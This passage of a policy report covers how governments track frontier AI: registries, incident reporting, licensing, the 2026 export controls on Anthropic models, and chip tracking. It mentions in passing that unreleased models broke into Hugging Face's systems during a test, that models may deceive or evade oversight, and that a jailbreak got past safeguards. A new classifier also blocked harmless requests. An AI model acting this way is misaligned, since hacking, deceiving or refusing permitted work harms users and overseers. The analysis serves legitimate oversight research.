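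New York also has a registry, although it is a registry of companies. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened an online portal for it on 10 November 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the state code that creates the duty, lists what they must file:

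- the company's name and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and of its offices in New York
- its main owners, which for a private company means anyone with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the past five years
- three people whom officials can contact

A company renews this statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes hands. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed and divides its running costs among them.

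None of the listed items concerns a model's size, training or abilities, so the portal is much narrower than either registry proposal. It mostly shows who builds frontier models, which is already the easiest thing to find out. However, the office can require more information, and the law lets it consider new reporting duties by regulation. The portal could therefore move closer to the 2024 design without another vote in the legislature.

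A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The stated penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year without filing would cost a company $365,000 in daily penalties, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. The public list may be a stronger incentive to file, because customers and journalists can see which companies are missing.

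New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

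| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filing | Notice within two weeks of meeting the test | None | Company registration by 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Stolen weights | 5 days | Only if someone dies or is injured | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation |

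The difference in how the rules treat stolen weights matters most for tracking. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it quietly, a developer that had signed the EU's Code would have five days to report the breach. Neither state law would treat the theft as a critical safety incident unless it led to death or injury, and by then the thieves could have made many more copies.

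In both states, all frontier developers must report incidents, but the clauses that set the fines mention only large developers. Under those clauses, a new company with a powerful model and few sales would face no fine for failing to report.

Illinois will join California and New York in regulating frontier AI on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three laws together because all combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. From 2028, Illinois will also require outside audits of large developers, which California and New York do not.

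A developer that operates in several states could report the same event to each of them on a different schedule. New York's AI office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, considering how severe the incident is and whether the danger continues. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which suits New York because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. California officials could then learn of an incident within days, well before their own 15-day deadline.

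Sharing would work only if the reports stayed confidential. New York exempts them from its public-records law, even after the office has passed them on. But another state's records law might treat its copy differently, so the states would probably need an agreement before they exchanged anything sensitive.

### Models used only inside a company

Filing duties that begin at release don't cover what a company does with a model beforehand. New York requires a developer to publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or test the model doesn't count. A company could use the model in its own research for months before having to publish anything about it. McKernon and colleagues' registry would have the same gap, although they acknowledge that a model can cause harm before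 release, for example if developers lose control of it in testing or somebody leaks the weights.

The EU's notice can come earlier because it depends on compute. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that kept a model entirely in-house could therefore argue that it had no duty to notify.

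Narayan warns that some of the most serious risks may appear before a model is released. During a test in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face.

California and New York separately require large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while in New York it needs the office's approval. New York also requires each developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the developer's oversight.

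These quarterly summaries are the only regular filings in either state that deal specifically with unreleased models. The law does not require a list of internal models, their training compute, their test scores or the number of staff who use them, so an official could read every summary and still not know how many unreleased models a company was running. Biden's order would have been more useful for tracking these models because it required developers to report the training itself.

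Officials learn a little more from incident reports. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or very large financial losses, which are unlikely to be the first sign of trouble inside a laboratory. The exception is deception by a model, which can qualify even if nobody was hurt. However, the developer must report deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. This exemption spares officials many routine test results, but it also allows a company to find worrying behaviour in its own tests without having to report it as an incident.

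In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal disclosure rule. DiMolfetta reports that it would give the government a closer view of how companies use AI to develop new models, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton works out how the government should deal with developers. The state summaries cover this use of AI only where a company has assessed it as a source of catastrophic risk. The proposed rule would cover it directly, so officials could see whether AI was taking over more of the research even if the company saw no danger in that.

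### Objections and early evidence

Critics of registries can reasonably doubt that a company with something to hide would file truthfully. Volkswagen gave American regulators false emissions results for years by using software that detected official tests and lowered the cars' emissions during them. Independent road tests exposed the difference. AI developers submit results from tests they largely run themselves, and a registry office has no comparable way to check those results if the model never leaves the company.

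State lawmakers have partly answered this objection. California and New York prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California protects employees who report violations. New York also requires a company that removes trade secrets from a published document to describe what it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. These rules make lying riskier, since one unhappy employee can expose it. They do less about honest mistakes and badly designed tests, which employees may not recognise as problems. The RAISE Act gives New York's office no express right to inspect a developer's models or computers.

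New York has announced a research centre that will examine AI systems for safety, security, privacy risks and vulnerability to manipulation, CBS News reported in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre could test released models and compare the results with what their developers published. Unreleased models would be harder to check without their developers' cooperation.

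Entries can also become out of date. McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year, so an official might read information almost six months old. New York requires renewal only every two years, but the long interval matters less because names and addresses change slowly and a company must report material changes sooner. If the state later added model details to the portal, companies would need to renew much more often.

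A good registry would be a target for theft. Test results could show criminals which models help most with an attack, and the locations of hardware and the names of people with access to a model could help spies or saboteurs. Hackers have breached government databases before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-check records on more than 20 million people. McKernon and colleagues recommend collecting only what officials need and securing it well. New York's current registration records would be of little use to a thief because much of their content is already public. The quarterly summaries are more sensitive, so the law requires the office to restrict them to authorised staff.

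This protection also prevents researchers and the public from seeing the incident reports. From January 2028, New York's office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Because the law covers only a handful of companies, the office may have to leave out a good deal to keep readers from guessing which company had a particular incident.

New York's registration form should take a lawyer a few hours, and the leading developers published safety frameworks before the law required them, so the direct burden is small. Duplicate reporting is a more serious complaint. If a model caused a death through loss of control, its developer might have to report to New York within three days, to the EU within ten and to California within fifteen, on different forms and under different definitions. New York's office can accept a federal report instead if the federal standard is at least as strict,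 but the law has no such provision for reports to other states. McKernon and colleagues recommend that governments recognise one another's registrations, which would help only if they first agreed on what an entry should contain.

AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start. Its support suggests that the main dispute is now about how much developers should disclose and who should check it.

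There is little evidence from the first year. California's incident reports are confidential, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot count the reports or judge their quality. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the state still has to improve several things, including its capacity to evaluate models and how much information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also want it to prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research, which would make the quarterly summaries on internal use far more important.

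New York is still hiring staff to review what companies submit. Its AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). After 1 January, anyone can make a first check of the registry by comparing its published list of companies with the developers already known to train frontier models.

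## Licences and review before release

A company that registers with New York's AI office still decides when to release a model. Under a licensing system, the developer has to apply to the government and wait for its decision on the release, so officials also learn about the model in advance.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a licensing system would fare in American courts. It considers licences to train a model, to publish its weights, and to let customers use it through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Governments also license exports, and in June 2026 the United States used that power to cut off access to an AI model for the first time.

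| Licence to | The developer needs permission before | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Starting a large training run | Officials must judge a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Release | Offering a model to the public or publishing its weights | Internal use continues without permission |
| Export | Sending a model, or possibly access to it, to foreigners | Domestic users are largely unaffected |
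| Give access | Letting particular customers use a hosted model | It has no effect once the weights are public |

A training licence can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but officials must decide whether to grant it based on little more than a plan and a compute figure. A release licence lets officials test the finished model, but it comes too late to cover internal use or theft before release.

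Other industries require several permissions. Mark and Scher point to nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI developer could similarly need approval for a training run and again for the release. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft's design and then its production. A medicine goes through laboratory work, clinical trials and official review, and monitoring continues after it goes on sale. These regulators have an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because they oversee physical products that can't be downloaded.

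### The debate of 2023

The best-known case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and co-authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might come too late. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. And models spread quickly, because developers publish them, thieves steal them or competitors reproduce them.

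Anderljung and co-authors proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to make companies comply. The standards would require a developer to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results and keep monitoring the model afterwards. A regulator could enforce them with fines, or require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They wanted such heavy rules only for the most capable models, and warned that large companies might capture the regulator and that licensing could slow useful work.

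Guha and co-authors replied to proposals of this kind in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They doubted that a regulator could license models without an agreed safety standard or enough expert staff. Established companies can handle a long application more easily than newcomers or open-source projects, so licensing might protect the firms it was meant to restrain. They were also sceptical of registration, because a government has to define what it is registering and know what it will do with the information.

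Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Guha's co-authors, had also co-written the 2023 proposal for a national registry. The two positions are compatible, because a registry limited to a few large models avoids much of the problem of definition. Anthropic has since named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer.

The objection about standards has held up better than the objection about expertise. By 2026, government laboratories in the United States and Britain were testing frontier models before release. But when American officials had to decide that summer whether a flaw in one model's safeguards was serious, they and the developer had no shared scale for measuring its severity.

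### China's filing system

China already runs a large system of review before release. Interim rules in force since August 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes chatbots, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

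The company applies to the regulator's office in its province. It submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Provincial officials test the service and send the application to the national office for a final decision. A company that builds its service on another firm's filed model, without altering it, can usually complete a shorter registration in its province.

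TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, set the pass marks for the tests until a national standard replaced it in November 2025. It required a company to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers drew at least 1,000 of these questions, and 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit kept developers from passing by blocking every sensitive subject.

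The Chinese word for this process, *bei'an*, means filing for the record, but it works much like a licence. A company whose application fails can't lawfully open the service to the public, though it can correct the faults and apply again. The regulator can order an unfiled service to shut down.

The national list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and 748 a year later. Each entry is public and gives the service's name, company, province and filing date. The list is a poor guide to frontier models because many entries are narrow products for a single industry, and none gives training compute. The rules also exempt research and internal use that never reaches the Chinese public. The tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers.

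### Executive Order 14409

The American review of 2026 had the opposite emphasis. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, concerned cyberattacks and hardly mentioned other dangers. Section 3 required officials to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models", so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered.

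The order also called for a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer could ask whether a model still under development was covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "other trusted partners". It could also work with officials to choose those partners, who would get early access so that they could strengthen their defences. The order set no limit on how long the partners' exclusive access could last, and did not specify what would happen if officials still objected on the thirtieth day.

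Section 3 ended by stating that nothing in it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, noted that major developers might decline to take part in the voluntary scheme, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order gave agencies a good deal of new work but no new money.

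Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework. They made their first decision to stop a model on 12 June.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

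Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. This included access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

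The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. They had found a jailbreak, a way to get Fable 5 past its safeguards. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much it mattered. According to the administration, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

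Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but they would be risky to invent because anyone could test the models, and the administration has published no evidence against them.

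The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick removed the requirement for both models. In a further letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

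In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to the security commitments.

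For tracking purposes, the promises were more useful than the export controls. The controls kept a model from foreign users for less than three weeks, whereas early access would let officials examine each major model before its release. But the government negotiated this access with one company, under a letter that it never published.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. But on 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemptions, it released the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. The company said the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

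The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events together amount to licensing. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes Trump on most questions, but its inference is hard to avoid. A developer that asks for permission, waits for it and then announces that it has been granted is behaving much like a licence holder. Unlike a licence holder, though, OpenAI would have broken no published rule by releasing the model anyway, and it had no formal decision to challenge in court.

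The administration completed its voluntary framework at the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Companies could submit closed models for review on agreed security terms, and the document said that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The text was still secret by 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

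Even without the text, outsiders can judge the process by what the people it affects can find out about it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments can reasonably review models with advanced cyber abilities. She wants developers to be able to find out what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who chooses the early users, how to appeal, and what the public will learn. The GPT-5.6 review did poorly on all five. Roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access by early August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

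Her most useful proposal is a fixed deadline for the government's decision. If the government missed it, the developer could release the model. Officials who wanted more time would have to name a law that allowed it and give reasons in writing. This would give the government a reason to avoid delay. But a backlog of reviews could let a harmful model through by default, so the agency would need enough staff to meet the deadline.

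De Mooy doesn't ask officials to publish the tests themselves. Export rules have long set public limits for encryption and computer hardware while keeping the assessment methods secret. Developers could tell from a public compute threshold whether to expect a review, and officials could then use a classified test to decide the outcome.

### Can export law control access to a model?

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never before used one to cover every foreign national.

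According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about such services. But a worldwide ban that also covered Canadians and Germans was much harder to justify under a rule about particular countries.

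The legal argument depends on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that, of the possibilities, the weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the flaw.

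Export rules might also apply to the model's answers, since they cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. Some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer that explained how to build one might count. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block them, which was in dispute.

Commerce has consistently rejected the remaining possibility, that access alone is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, it told companies that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies that sell software over the internet have relied on those opinions for years. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to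 extend export law to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

*Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 24 June that Legion, an American company with developers in Canada, had sued over the loss of Fable 5. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. Six days later the department withdrew the licence requirement. That left no ban to lift, so the case may well end without a ruling on whether access is an export. No public ruling appears to have followed. The department could therefore make the same claim again, and the next company to receive a letter would have no precedent to rely on.

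Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route under existing law. Officials could identify the technical features that worry them, then publish a temporary control in a category of the export rules meant for new technologies. Every developer would then know the limit. This would address the complaint that Commerce had singled out one company, but it would not settle the argument about remote access.

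### Licensing by statute, and free speech

A general licensing system would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, a US agency can't claim a power of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly granted it. Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules for AI would fall under this doctrine. An executive order can direct federal agencies and invite companies to cooperate, but it can't make it an offence to release a model without permission.

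Congress would also have to respect the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it. He argued that this was a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens. A district court agreed that his source code was protected speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

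Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write under the First Amendment, but not a model's weights, which are closer to object code. They also think the amendment probably covers text that people use a model to produce, as it does text produced with any other tool. A release licence could therefore affect protected speech even if the weights are not protected.

That would not make licensing impossible. Courts have allowed cities to require parade permits and states to review films, if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a decision within a short, specified time and a prompt chance to go to court. A licensing law with clear criteria, a deadline and an appeal would have a reasonable chance of meeting that standard. The informal process of summer 2026 had none of these, so a developer would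 have had a much stronger free-speech case against it.

Secrecy orders for AI research would be harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher think a court would treat them as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The government could show this more easily for a bomb design than for a training method that might help someone build a dangerous model several years later.

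A more practical problem is that making a rule can take longer than developing a new generation of models, because agencies normally have to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them. Congress could set the aims in law and let an agency update the tests quickly. But the more Congress leaves to the agency, the easier it is for a company to argue that Congress never authorised a particular rule.

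### The task force and Congress

The White House has so far preferred agreements to legislation. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). He told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which changed the names of several federal bodies.

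One of them is the Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this began a 120-day period, due to end on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. At the meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

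The task force is also building a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but did not say what law a company would break by reporting late. In practice, companies may comply for fear of receiving a letter like the one the government sent in June.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace this arrangement. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Congressional Research Service described in July as a discussion draft, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch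 Act, as early attempts to define when the government may restrict a model. In mid-October Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, still called the federal system "de facto" because it had no basis in statute.

The think tank would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress could overturn it. Anthropic takes a similar position. Even in its statement on the shutdown, the company supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier, along with protection against political favouritism.

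### Time to repair, and power to abuse

A review before release gives defenders time. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. If the bank gets the model weeks earlier, it has a chance to repair the worst flaws first. This was the purpose of the trusted-partner stage in the executive order, and of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos 5. It is a good argument for short delays if the partners use the time to make repairs. Early access also favours the organisations chosen as partners, and a rural hospital may need the time more than a large technology company does.

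Review also has to continue after release. Government and private testers had examined Fable 5 for weeks, but Amazon's researchers still found a technique that led Anthropic to change its safeguards. A government that could act only before launch could not have responded if someone had discovered a much worse problem on the third day. The developer of a closed model can withdraw access within hours, as Anthropic did, so a power to suspend access can stop most further use.

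The same power puts every customer at risk. Hospitals, universities and banks that had built services on Fable 5 lost it without warning. De Mooy points out that they now depend on a supplier that the government can switch off without published criteria. To avoid this risk, a company could move to an open-weight model on its own computers, which the government would find harder to track.

Favouritism is the most serious objection to a discretionary system. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly grants one political party early access before an election, or approves one company's model while delaying a competitor's. No public evidence shows that either has happened. But the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls. The government reportedly did not plan to impose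 similar controls on other comparably capable models.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In another case, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case concerned the export letter, which may have been a sincere response to Amazon's report. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because the department kept its evidence secret.

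Independent testing would help to answer such suspicions, but the administration has moved away from it. De Mooy wrote that, days after the executive order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described how officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House has good reasons to want test results quickly, but this link makes it harder for developers to believe that the centre's findings are purely technical.

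American review has even less influence on foreign developers. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies' wish to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, so the decision to leave released open models alone exempted many of the systems that worried officials most. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June controls denied foreign users Fable 5 but left them a Chinese model that could find the same flaws.

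Other tools the administration has considered include an order requiring American companies to guarantee the security of any Chinese model they host, an official warning against using such models, and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. These could limit the use of Chinese models in the United States, but they would not require Chinese laboratories to submit new models for testing. American officials would therefore normally first see a model when it was released.

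## Finding the chips and data centres

A government that can't make a foreign laboratory submit its models can still look for the computers that train them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why computing power is easier to track than data or algorithms. Large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity, officials can count the chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them. A handful of companies design the leading chips, and most of those companies depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

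### Where the records stop

Each step in making and selling Nvidia's chips leaves some kind of record. Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC makes the processors. The finished chips go mostly to server makers, which often put eight in a machine and sell the machines to cloud companies, directly or through distributors.

| Stage | What the records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | How many chips the factory made, with serial numbers | Companies keep the figures secret |
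| First sale | The buyer's name and, for controlled exports, a licence | The buyer may be an intermediary |
| Resale | A private contract between two companies | The chip's maker may never hear of it |
| Installation | Building permits and satellite pictures of the site | The type of chip inside |
| Rental | The cloud company's bills | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |

The biggest gap is at resale. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance limits. Ansari points out that these controls rely on officials being able to check who has a chip after the sale, notice when it moves through a third country, and stop a banned company from renting the same computing power elsewhere. The controls provide no way to do any of this.

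An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre may have been sold legally. The US government still allows sales of the H200, an older model, case by case, but not of the newer Blackwell generation. To tell whether a chip was smuggled, an official would need to know which model it was, when it arrived and whether the seller had a licence.

Chinese developers can also use restricted chips that never enter China. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were working remotely on advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could still be at the locations listed in their export papers.

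### How many chips do smugglers move?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the witness at that hearing on 3 December. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told Scott, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. It was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Both statements could be true, because a company can check its direct customer properly and still not know where a server goes when that customer resells it.

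Senators also questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, and they are still pursuing the subject. In *Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported that the committee had authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Huang gave no number in his admission, and outside estimates are very rough. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Grunewald and Fist used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000.

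The size of one alleged scheme suggests that the bottom of that range is too low. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarises an NBC report. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, that sum would buy about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges, and the sales may not date from 2024.

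An analyst could instead subtract the chips visible in known data centres from the chips that manufacturers have sold, but the result would be too imprecise to detect even 140,000 H100s. Epoch AI, whose public survey of data centres is among the most detailed, thinks it has found only about 46% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued. Epoch AI had counted 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide by January 2026, so 140,000 H100s would be less than 1% of the total, which is within the margin of error.

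### A register of chips

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide registry that follows chips from the factory to their users. They want governments to be able to pause large training runs, but the same records would help a government that only wanted to catch smugglers. A useful entry would look much like a car's registration:

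- the chip's serial number, and a way to check its identity electronically
- its type, maker and date of manufacture
- its current owner and every earlier one
- the address of the data centre
- any repair, resale or scrapping

Officials could then look for inconsistent claims. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so a company that registered 50,000 at one address would need about 75 megawatts there. If the site had a 20-megawatt supply, most of the chips would have to be somewhere else or switched off.

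A registry could handle the number of chips, since national car registers already hold tens of millions of entries. But it would rely on owners to supply the information, and a smuggler could report a working chip as scrapped or not report a sale. Owners would also have to register the millions of chips already in use. The registry would work much better if officials could get a chip's location from the chip itself.

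### Measuring distance by delay

Timing a signal can help locate a chip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it and sends the result back. The signature shows that the right chip answered, and the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

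greatest cable distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip is at most 1,000 km away by cable. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend, routers cause delays and the chip needs time to sign the answer.

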